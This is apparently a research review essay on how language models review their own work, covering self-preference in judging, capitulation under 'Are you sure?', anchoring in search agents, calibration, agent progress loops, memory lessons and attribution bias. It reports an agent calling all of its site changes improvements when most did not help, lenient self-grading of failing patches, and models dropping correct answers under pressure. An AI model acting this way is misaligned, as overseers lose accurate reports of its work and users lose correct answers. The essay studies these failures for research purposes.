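One possible cause is commitment. People often defend a course of action because they chose it, and Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier turn has a similar effect on its later judgements. A model doesn't remember making the choice, so commitment can only mean that an answer in an assistant message makes later text more likely to agree with it. This would explain why GPT-5 rated the same patch differently depending on where it appeared. But it doesn't explain why most of the bias disappeared when another model's patch was put in the same place.

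A model might judge its own work more leniently because the text is familiar to it. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to the model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' answers at similar levels of perplexity. Among the most predictable answers, its measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. It was 1.88 for programming answers that the judges recognised as their own. Familiarity therefore doesn't account for all self-preference, and recognition seems to matter too.

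Chae and colleagues' story experiment also counts against familiarity. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for selection quality and each judge's strictness. This analysis excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, but an analysis of all ten that let the effect vary by judge also found no significant preference. However, the selections may have been too subtle a clue for the judges to recognise.

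Familiarity alone also can't explain why a model rates the same patch differently depending on where it appears, since the words are equally familiar everywhere. Commitment and familiarity together explain Khullar and colleagues' results better than either does alone. The bias is strongest when text that resembles the model's own appears where its own text would normally be. That would also explain why telling a model in a fresh context that it wrote the text has only a small effect.

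A third possible cause is that chat models are usually trained on polished answers, which rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then correcting it. *Self-Correction Bench* tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76%. The model improved on maths problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about maths, which suggests that it had learned a habit of correcting errors rather than new maths.

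The researchers also found a pattern in the internal activity of two small models that distinguished an error in a user's message from one in the model's own answer. While Llama-3.1-8B processed its own error, they shifted its activity towards the pattern for an error in a user's message. This raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The text did not change, so the model's internal record of whose turn contained the error must have affected correction. Accuracy was still far below the 65% the model reached when the error really was in a user's message. Adding "Wait" produced almost none of this shift, so it must help in some other way.

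Training is the explanation with the best experimental support for why models fail to interrupt and correct their own answers. Reasoning models, which learn from many examples of correction, had little or no blind spot in the benchmark. But such training doesn't seem to stop models from rating their own finished work leniently, since GPT-5, a reasoning model, still inflated the ratings of its own failing patches.

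## Does review make a model surer of its first answer, or too ready to drop it?

A model that is lenient towards its own work may keep a wrong answer, but models also give up right answers when a prompt implies that something is wrong. Giving up a right answer in this way is called capitulation, and it is the opposite failure to entrenchment. For example, the expense agent capitulates if it correctly approves the €180 bill, then apologises and rejects it because the harness sends the prompt "Are you sure?"

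The same model can become surer of its first answer or too ready to drop it, because a review prompt often implies something about the answer. A prompt that shows the answer and only allows a change gives the model no reason to make one, while a request to find the error implies that there is one. If a harness sends every decision for review, the request is no evidence of whether a given decision is right. A colleague's question can be evidence, because people seldom question a colleague's decision that looks fine to them.

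### The effect of seeing the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, produced both failures in the same models. Their experiment had four steps:

1. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers used the probability it gave to its choice as a measure of its confidence.
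2. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".
3. The same prompt described an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer replaced with "xx" too. It did not really exist.
4. The model gave a final answer.

When the adviser's answer was hidden, the second prompt contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o then changed 35.2% of its answers when it could not see its first answer, but only 0.7% when it could. Hiding the first answer works much like a re-sampling baseline. Hao and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction for GPT-4o on science questions.

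Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model and the main subject of the experiment, never changed its first answer when it could see that answer and received no advice. Its retention rate was therefore 100%, and its repair rate was zero, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Seeing its first answer also made the model surer of it. Its confidence was on average 21 percentage points higher than an ideal reasoner's when the answer was visible, but almost exactly matched the ideal when the answer was hidden.

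In a much easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's right answers with wrong ones. Gemma changed 74.5% of these, compared with 8.8% of its real answers, so it must have considered the question again and not simply copied the answer. It still kept about a quarter of the obviously wrong answers.

The effect disappeared when Gemma was told that the visible answer came from another language model. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Khullar and colleagues found that naming an author made little difference to ratings in a fresh context, so naming the source may matter more when a model chooses an answer than when it scores one. However, Gemma was also told that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could have made the visible answer less persuasive.

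### Too much weight on disagreement

Models changed far more answers when the adviser disagreed. The table shows the percentage of answers they changed, averaged over all stated accuracies. o1-preview was an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 |

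GPT-4o thus kept almost every visible answer when it received no advice and dropped most of them when the adviser disagreed.

Good advice should change some answers. To find out how many, Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. If a model has confidence p in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its new confidence in that answer should be

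p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this gives 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. The model should be less sure, but its first answer is still more likely to be right. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A shift that large would take its confidence from 80% to 37%, and the model would switch answers.

The formula leaves p unchanged when an adviser has 50% accuracy on a two-option question, because the advice is no better than a coin toss. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma changed most of the hidden answers in which it had less than 77% confidence, although some of these would have changed without any advice.

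One possible cause is sycophancy, a tendency to defer to other people's views that training on human ratings can encourage. But a model that simply deferred would also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma's response to agreement was only about 10% larger than the ideal. Kumaran and colleagues therefore propose two separate tendencies, one to stand by a visible answer and one to overreact to contradiction. In their main task, models had to recall a fact and answer in fixed wording, which left most of them no room to reason about the advice.

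### "Are you sure?"

A model may also change its answer when it is challenged but not given an opposing answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, answer questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

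| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| User has a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| User's teacher said the answer is wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

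Models changed right answers more than twice as often when the plain question also included "I don't think so", even though the phrase gave no reason for the doubt.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they could partly tell them apart, but not well enough for review to help. When asked "Are you sure?", they changed wrong answers only about 1.5 times as often as right ones. At that ratio, accuracy falls whenever more than about 60% of first answers are right, even if every change to a wrong answer corrects it.

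The drops also varied widely between models, with GPT-4 losing 6.4 points on average and Claude 1.3 losing 35.1. All the models tested are long out of date, so the sizes of these drops are of historical interest. But Yang and colleagues later found that the same question lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy round after round. A harness normally sends its review request in a user message, so the model may be unable to tell a routine "Are you sure?" from one sent by a doubtful customer.

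### A wrong idea at the start of a search

A user can also give the model a hint before it answers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents search small collections of invented documents to find who wrote an invented work. In each collection, three first-hand records supported the right author and three later records supported someone else. The agent could search or open documents up to eight times in total. In one condition, the user named the wrong author as a guess and asked the agent to check it.

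The table shows the change in results, in percentage points, when that guess was added to the question, over about 200 collections. A "contrary document" is one that supported the right author.

| Model | Right answer | Search returned a contrary document | Agent opened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
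| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

In the first six models, wrong answers rose by 10.7 to 43.5 points, and the rest of the lost accuracy came from refusals to choose. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the data were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than five points in either direction. Sonnet 5 narrowly missed that standard but showed no sign of harm. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, gave too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

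The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%. The search tool matched words, so it returned documents containing that name. Luna may have been looking for confirmation or may just have copied the name from the question. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened a contrary document but often still gave the wrong answer.

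These agents may have trusted the user too much, so the result does not show that they stick to their own ideas. In another condition, Xiao and Yu asked each agent to state a hypothesis before it searched. The changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only statistically clear one was an improvement in GLM-5. Xiao and Yu do not conclude that models give up their own guesses more readily than a user's, because the guesses differed in content and correctness. The user's guess always named the wrong candidate, whereas an agent guessing about an invented work would seldom come up with a name from the documents.

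A fair test of whether authorship matters has to present the same material under two labels. Xiao and Yu did this in a different search task, describing ten steps along a dead end either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's notes. The label made no clear difference to how often any model moved to a productive line of search. However, seeing the dead end made Qwen3-Next 63.5 percentage points less likely to change direction than seeing an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and seven other models 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely.

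This seems to conflict with the latitude experiment, where authorship mattered, but the two setups differ in at least two ways. A list of searches contains no answer to defend, and the search agents could look for more evidence, while Gemma had only its memory and the visible answer.

### Does longer reasoning add confidence without accuracy?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning can entrench a wrong answer without an outside hint. They claim that beyond some length, further reasoning can raise a model's confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer 47 trick questions, with instructions that ranged from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1.

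The table gives their results as percentages or percentage points. Each confidence figure is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Gap | Confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 49.3 | 95.4 | 4.4 |
| Brief | 73.2 | 24.9 | 98.1 | 10.4 |
| Step by step | 65.3 | 33.6 | 98.9 | 5.0 |
| Exhaustive | 73.9 | 24.5 | 98.4 | 1.5 |

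Between no reasoning and the most reasoning, the model's confidence rose by three points and its accuracy by 28. It was badly overconfident throughout, but reasoning halved the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Only the step from brief to step-by-step reasoning fits the claim, since accuracy fell by eight points while confidence rose slightly. With only 47 questions, that result could easily be due to chance.

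The paper's case for a drift in calibration depends on the last column, which cannot be right if it describes the same responses as the others. To calculate calibration error, one groups answers by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the sizes of those gaps. If wₘ is the share of answers in group m, then

|Σ wₘ(confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ)| ≤ Σ wₘ|confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

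The calibration error cannot be smaller than the size of the overall gap, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the overall gap but not in the error. Without reasoning, however, the reported error is 4.4 points and the reported gap is 49.3.

Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence rating. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that uncertain responses may have been excluded more often, which would exaggerate the measured overconfidence.

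They also offer a proof that confidence rises with the length of the reasoning while accuracy stays the same. It makes these assumptions:

- The model picks a hypothesis before it starts to reason.
- Each further token is at least as likely as the one before to support that hypothesis.
- The model's confidence rises with the share of supporting tokens.
- The final answer is right only if the first hypothesis was right.

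The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the last one rules out any correction and the middle two make confidence grow, so the proof assumes the commitment it is meant to explain. Hiremath and Hiremath call their model an idealisation and accept that real models can revise a hypothesis. Their data suggest that this happened, because accuracy could not have risen from 46% to 74% if reasoning had never changed an answer. The comparison of visible and hidden answers in Gemma is much better evidence that a model can grow more confident without cause.

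### How should a review prompt be worded?

If models react so strongly to hints, the obvious remedy is a prompt that hints as little as possible. This fits Zhang's comparison of five instructions on BoolQ, where the neutral one did the least harm. Two of the others encouraged models to switch if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness, which is close to asking them to abandon correct answers. Pressing them harder to switch spoiled more additional answers than it corrected. The remaining two encouraged models to keep their first answers, but also did more harm than the neutral prompt. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages.

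A stricter approach is to allow a change only if the model can name a specific error. For maths problems, Zhang told the model to keep the previous answer unless it found a "concrete arithmetic or constraint contradiction". With this kind of instruction, OLMo-3-7B corrected none of its 786 wrong answers, though the harness had kept many first answers by default, while Llama-3.1-8B decided to change 731 answers. Llama's review corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong.

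Stav and colleagues used a similar rule. They told the model to act as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic", to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and to flag only specific mistakes. Such caution could explain Gemini 3 Pro's high retention and low repair rates on their open-ended problems, but the rates could equally reflect how few errors the model could recognise.

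A review instruction can also ask the model to take an action rather than judge its answer. Xiao and Yu told agents that had received the wrong guess to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 40.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.1 for GLM-5, 30.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax opened contrary documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. An instruction to open a source for each candidate helped less, with gains of 1.5 to 21.0 points in the four models that had improved. Xiao and Yu tried these instructions only when the guess was wrong, so their results don't measure how many right answers the instructions might turn into wrong ones.

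A pipeline may also use separate prompts to review an answer and to revise it, and the revision step may keep an answer that the review step rejected. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studied pipelines in which a reviewer accepts or rejects an answer and an executor, the model that wrote it, revises it after a rejection. In self-review, the reviewer rejected 18 of the right answers (35%). The executor returned 15 of them unchanged and turned the other three into wrong answers.

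The executor left the answer unchanged after 83% of the mistaken rejections but only 41% of all rejections, so it must have been more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. Even so, only 15% of rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% when the reviewer came from a different model family. If the executor had changed its answer after every mistaken rejection, accuracy would have fallen below that of the same pipeline with no review. A prompt that made the executor follow its reviewer more closely would have removed this protection against mistaken rejections.

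## What do reviews do in agents that work over many steps?

Suppose the expense agent has to process a month of claims and reviews its progress after every ten. Early on, it misreads "€50 per person" as €50 for each employee who files a claim. If it decides during a review that the work is on track, it applies the same misreading to the next ten claims and then to its summary for the finance department. A lenient review of a single answer leaves one error in place, but here it lets the agent make new ones. The agent may also write itself a lesson for next month, such as "reject client meals above €50". It would then repeat the error in a fresh context that doesn't show how the error arose.

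Even rare errors add up over a long task. If each step has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the result, the chance of getting through 50 steps without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A review after each step that repairs half the errors raises this to 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. A review that repairs only one error in 50 raises it to 37%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the review never spoils a correct step.

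### A checklist every three steps

Fan Huang (2026), in *ReFlect*, tested this kind of progress review in a pilot with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, two open models from 2024. Each model attempted ten problems in each of six areas: competition maths, logic, household planning, financial tables, scientific papers and software repair. It worked in three ways:

- It reasoned straight through to an answer.
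- It alternated between reasoning, actions and observations, a common agent format called ReAct.
- It used ReAct and filled in a checklist after every three steps. The checklist covered the state of the work, its consistency, its assumptions and its direction, and ended with a decision on how to proceed.

This gave 60 problems for each model and method. In an audit of 100 of Qwen's reflection blocks, 90 were boilerplate to the effect that there were no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and the work was on track. Only eight identified a real problem or led to a change of course, and five of those came from competition maths.

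The reviews changed Qwen's answer in one of 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and Llama's in none. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of changed answers extend up to 8.9% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. In *First Try Matters*, corrections made up a small share of reflections partly because most first answers were right. That can't explain why so few answers changed here, at least in maths, where both models got all ten problems wrong when they used the checklist.

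The checklist also caused loops in 4 of Qwen's runs and 14 of Llama's. The model typically generated a question about whether its answer was correct, restated the answer and repeated the question until it ran out of tokens.

Llama's result is weak evidence of how well it can review, because 85% of its runs contained no proper reflection block. The accuracy scores are also weak evidence, because each area had only ten problems, so a single problem changes a score by ten points. The scores for financial questions look unreliable too. Both models scored 10% in the pilot when they answered directly, but about 80% on the full set of 50 problems that the pilot's ten came from, apparently because the scoring had changed.

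Huang also reports that models accept a wrong answer in at least 76% of cases, whatever method they use to check it, but it is unclear what counts as a case. Only about one in five answers in these tests was right, so a checker that approved everything would be wrong about 80% of the time. The reported rate was 87% even for a checker with access to the correct answer, so it can't measure leniency alone.

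### Taking the decision away from the model

Huang's own system, ReFlect, uses ordinary code to detect errors. Its harness sorts each problem by its features, such as a table or a set of inference rules, and sends it to one of seven tools. For a maths problem, the model writes three short programs, and the harness runs them and takes the most common result. For household planning, a 212-line program checks whether each action the model proposes is possible at that point. When an output fails a check, the harness requests another or switches to a different tool.

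Huang compared ReFlect with direct answering on six models, using 50 problems in each of six areas. Outside software repair, average accuracy rose from 35.2% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 27.1% to 56.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In software repair, scores rose from zero to between 82% and 87%, but Huang tested only whether the patches were well formed, not whether they fixed anything.

Across all six areas, ReFlect solved on average 25.1% of the problems that a model had got wrong by answering directly, and failed on 7.5% of those the model had got right. If those rates stayed the same, ReFlect would raise accuracy for any model whose direct answers were less than about 77% accurate. However, ReFlect solves each problem from the beginning without seeing the direct answer, so these rates don't measure how often a review repairs or corrupts an answer.

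Most of ReFlect's gain over direct answering came from two task-specific tools, one for household tasks and one for software. For the two models in the pilot, ReFlect averaged 48.8% across all six areas with these tools and 28.9% without them, compared with about 27% for direct answering. The result therefore supports task-specific checking programs more than it supports the general design.

Huang's first design was more general and was meant to stop errors from spreading. Its harness listed the agent's assumptions and everything that depended on each one. If the expense agent withdrew its reading of the €50 limit, for example, the harness would flag every decision based on it. But the harness had to extract this list from the model's own text, and for 84% of problems it found no evidence to record. The correction steps ran at most 5% of the time. Average accuracy was 15.0%, the same as for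 direct answering under the same scoring.

### Who decides whether there is progress?

A program can check whether a household action is possible, but many agents have goals that no one can check by reading their work. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to get more people to sign up for a web service. It could edit the landing page, the text and the sign-up steps.

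A simulator took the place of real users. It calculated how many people in a fixed group would sign up, based on four features: whether the page had a clear call to action, how large it was, how long its text was and how many steps the process took. The agent had no access to the simulator. Each run had six cycles:

1. The agent changed the site and explained why the change would help.
2. An evaluator accepted or rejected the change.
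3. A separate monitor recorded how the change affected the number of sign-ups.
4. The harness kept an accepted change and undid a rejected one. It then told the agent the verdict and started the next cycle.

Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first relied on the agent's report and accepted any real edit that came with a reason. The second was a separate, stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was prompted to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier. The third accepted a change only if sign-ups rose in the simulator.

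The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes produced either no gain or a loss. The table shows averages over three runs with each evaluator. The site started with 33 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that did not help | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Best sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
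| Strong judge | 44% | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

The evaluator's rule produces the zeros in the last row, so they are not findings. The top row shows how a site can get worse while its agent reports steady progress. In one run, the first three changes removed needless steps and rewrote a weak landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an email field to the landing page. Each sounded sensible, but together they reduced sign-ups to 91.

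The strong judge erred in both directions. It accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected two rewrites over suspected broken links, though they would have added 15 and 16. It could detect that a change made the page longer, but not predict how much that would matter to the simulated users. The percentages correspond to accepting 4 of 10 unhelpful changes and 5 of 8 helpful ones. These are too few cases to show that the judge did better than chance, or how much better another judge could have done.

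Park and Choi then ran a control task in which evaluators could judge success from the work itself. The page had to meet five requirements, including a form, an email field and 40 to 80 words of text, and every evaluator received the list. The strong judge now made no mistakes, so it did as well as the measured evaluator. Half the changes accepted on the agent's own report still didn't improve the page, though most of these were harmless polishing after it had met all five requirements.

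This supports Park and Choi's explanation that the judge failed because it lacked information about the outcome. The agent also did about as well when it was told only whether the measured evaluator had accepted its change (110 final sign-ups) as when it was given the full sign-up figures (113). The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from stopping bad changes, and less from teaching the agent what users want.

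The experiment is a pilot with one unnamed agent model, one unnamed judge and one open-ended task. The evaluator that relied on the agent's report involved little review, because the harness accepted changes without requiring the agent to look for faults in them. The size of the judge's error depends on the simulator, in which customer praise could lengthen a page but could not increase trust in the service. One of the judge's supposed errors was arguably good advice. It rejected removing a verification step because the change would produce unverified sign-ups, which the simulator counted as a gain.

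### False lessons in memory

Agents can carry a review's conclusions from one attempt to the next as written lessons. In the Reflexion loop, the agent is correctly told that it failed but has to work out why. Dixit and colleagues examined what such agents wrote, mostly using old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo attempting ALFWorld's household tasks.

They first looked for memories that had stopped changing by measuring the share of an agent's lessons, after the first, that were at least 85% similar to an earlier one. This share was at least half in 16 of the 50 tasks where the agent had written any lessons. None of the 121 lessons from these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the harness gave it the correct task again at the start of every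 attempt.

To test whether the lessons did harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two on its first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It did not solve the other 14 within its limit of ten attempts, and the researchers conclude that these were too hard for it.

The original logs give reason to doubt that conclusion. They appear to show the agent solving ten of those 14 tasks within ten attempts, even with false lessons in memory, although the paper's summary counts all 16 as unsolved. The two sets of runs may therefore have differed in more than memory. It is also odd that an agent would succeed when every lesson it had stored described the wrong object, and a mismatch between the logs and the task labels could produce the same pattern. The two tasks that became easier without memory are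 suggestive, but too few to be strong evidence.

Dixit and colleagues also tried to make the lessons more accurate. A program searched the record for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, then listed them in the prompt for the next lesson. After this change, 86% of lessons named the right object, and repetition fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task, so the model could have copied the object's name from there. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

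GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its lessons without this help but solved only two tasks, so a lesson can describe the task correctly and still not help the agent do it.

### Whose fault was it?

What an agent learns from a mistake also depends on who or what it blames. If the expense agent decides that a vague policy caused its mistake, it has no reason to change how it reads policies. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character or ability for other people's, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the same tendency in language models.

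In one experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could have come from a slow server or faulty code. In half of them, an agent worked for a person, and in the other half, one agent planned and another carried out the plan. Six models read each record twice and each time had to choose between a fault in the agent and an outside cause. For one reading, the system prompt described the model as the agent reflecting on its own work, and for the other, as an outside auditor.

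The table shows how many verdicts out of 100 changed with the role. "Expected" means that the model blamed outside causes when it was the actor and blamed the agent when it was the observer. "Reverse" means the opposite.

| Model | Agent and person: expected | Agent and person: reverse | Two agents: expected | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
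| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the role had stayed the same, because a model's answers vary between runs. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the gap between the columns measures the bias better than the total number of changes. The gap is always in the expected direction, but for GPT-5 with two agents it is 13 cases in 100, compared with 33 changes in total.

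The models were not generally defensive. When an agent had worked for a person, they usually blamed the agent in both roles, and GPT-5.1 did so in 94 of 100 cases. The test measures only the effect of a role, because the models had not done the work that failed. Khullar and colleagues found that naming an author affected ratings much less than real authorship combined with the work's place in the conversation. These figures therefore may not predict how a model explains its own failures.

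As a remedy, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to base its verdict on evidence. They used questions about financial reports and requests for database queries. In both tasks, one step retrieves material and a second uses it to produce an answer, so the cause of a failure can be checked. A wrong answer was the answering agent's fault if the necessary material was there, and otherwise the fault lay outside that agent.

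GPT-5.1 wrote the training examples. Each began with the reaction typical of a role, such as an agent blaming missing material, followed by a test of that reaction against the evidence. It ended with a verdict and a next step, which was to search again, revise the answer or confirm it. Each question had two examples, one starting with a defensive agent's reaction and the other with a critical reviewer's, and both had to reach the same verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following this format, identifying the right cause and giving the right answer.

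The trained model, ReTAS, identified the cause correctly in 71.2% of the financial cases and 61.4% of the database cases. The best of three larger open models that were only prompted reached 54.9% and 55.6%. In 5.4% of the financial cases, ReTAS blamed outside causes when placed in the actor's role but blamed the agent when placed in the observer's role, compared with at least 13.5% for the larger models. The rates on the database cases were almost the same (10.2% and 10.4%).

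The answers themselves improved less. ReTAS scored 72.1 on the financial questions and 63.5 on the database queries, while the best of the three open models scored 71.0 and 60.9 after reviewing the case in both roles. GPT-5.1 scored 76.9 on the financial questions without any review. ReTAS had also trained on both kinds of task, which gave it an advantage over models that were only prompted.

### Lessons from bad luck

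A sound decision can fail by chance, and an agent that has to explain the failure may write a rule against that decision. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how often such a rule affects what an agent does next.

The study used 256 invented routine tasks, such as exporting sales records every night, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. In one example, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the first tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is still far above the second tool's 60.4%. The test had three steps:

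1. A model read a record of a previous run in which an agent had used the better tool, and the tool had failed because of a temporary fault.
2. The model wrote a lesson from the record. The instructions came, with small changes, from ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents that uses one prompt after a success and another after a failure.
3. In a fresh context, the same model saw the success rates, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It then named the tool it would call first.

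The note was either the lesson from the failure, an irrelevant fact, or a lesson from a run in which the better tool had succeeded. On average, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% for each of the other notes. The models had the full record every time, so the lesson added no information about the tools.

A reported failure might make a model switch tools even without a lesson. Nakayashiki therefore also measured how often models chose the worse tool after a success, and subtracted the effect of the reported failure with an irrelevant note in memory:

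effect of the lesson = (failure − success, with lesson) − (failure − success, with irrelevant note)

With the measured rates, this is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points. The lesson had this effect only when combined with the reported failure. When the prompt said the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool in 0.2% of cases.

The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used to calculate the average. The effect was small for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1 points). The table shows how often the other six models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. The last two columns show results with changed instructions for writing the lesson.

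| Model | Lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, allowed to change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

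The first change was an instruction to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time. The second was to use the same instructions after successes and failures, and to have the model say so if nothing needed to change. Across all 11 models, the first lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5% and the second to 3.1%. ReasoningBank's standard prompt for failures has the model explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong. That may be why permission to change nothing helped so much, but the second version differed from the standard prompt in two ways, and Nakayashiki did not test them separately.

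Choosing the other tool was not always a clear mistake. In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent, and the effect of the lesson was only 4.2 points. The effect was 18.1 points in the other half, where it was reasonable to suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. Every failure in the study was temporary, so the results don't show whether an agent with the two changes to its instructions would still learn from a permanent failure.

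The opposite case, a lucky success with the worse tool, had almost no effect. Models then chose that tool in 0.4% of cases when given the resulting lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. The success rates in the prompt showed that the tool was worse, and a model has less reason to look for something to change after a success.

A model can name the worse tool in a lesson without going on to use it. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons from failures, more often than any other model, but never chose it. In one lesson it wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". In three examples where the choice did change, the model had written a lesson about switching tools after an error within a run, then applied it to the start of the next run. Nakayashiki did not measure how common this was. The study also covers only one lesson, read once, so it doesn't show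 whether such rules build up or cancel out in an agent that keeps hundreds of them.

### Reflection that improved play

Board games avoid some of these problems, because the result is certain and the quality of each move can be calculated. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The best possible result is a draw, and a model that loses must have made a mistake.

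The simplest way to learn from a game is to store each move with the final result. In a lost game, this marks every move as bad, including the good ones. Their system, REAPER, adds two kinds of review:

- After each game, the model goes through it move by move. It judges whether each move was sound when it was played, and separately whether it helped or hurt the result. A good move in a lost game can therefore enter memory as a good move.
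- After every 20 games, the model combines its recent reflections with its existing rules into a new, short list of general rules. It can drop a rule that later games have contradicted.

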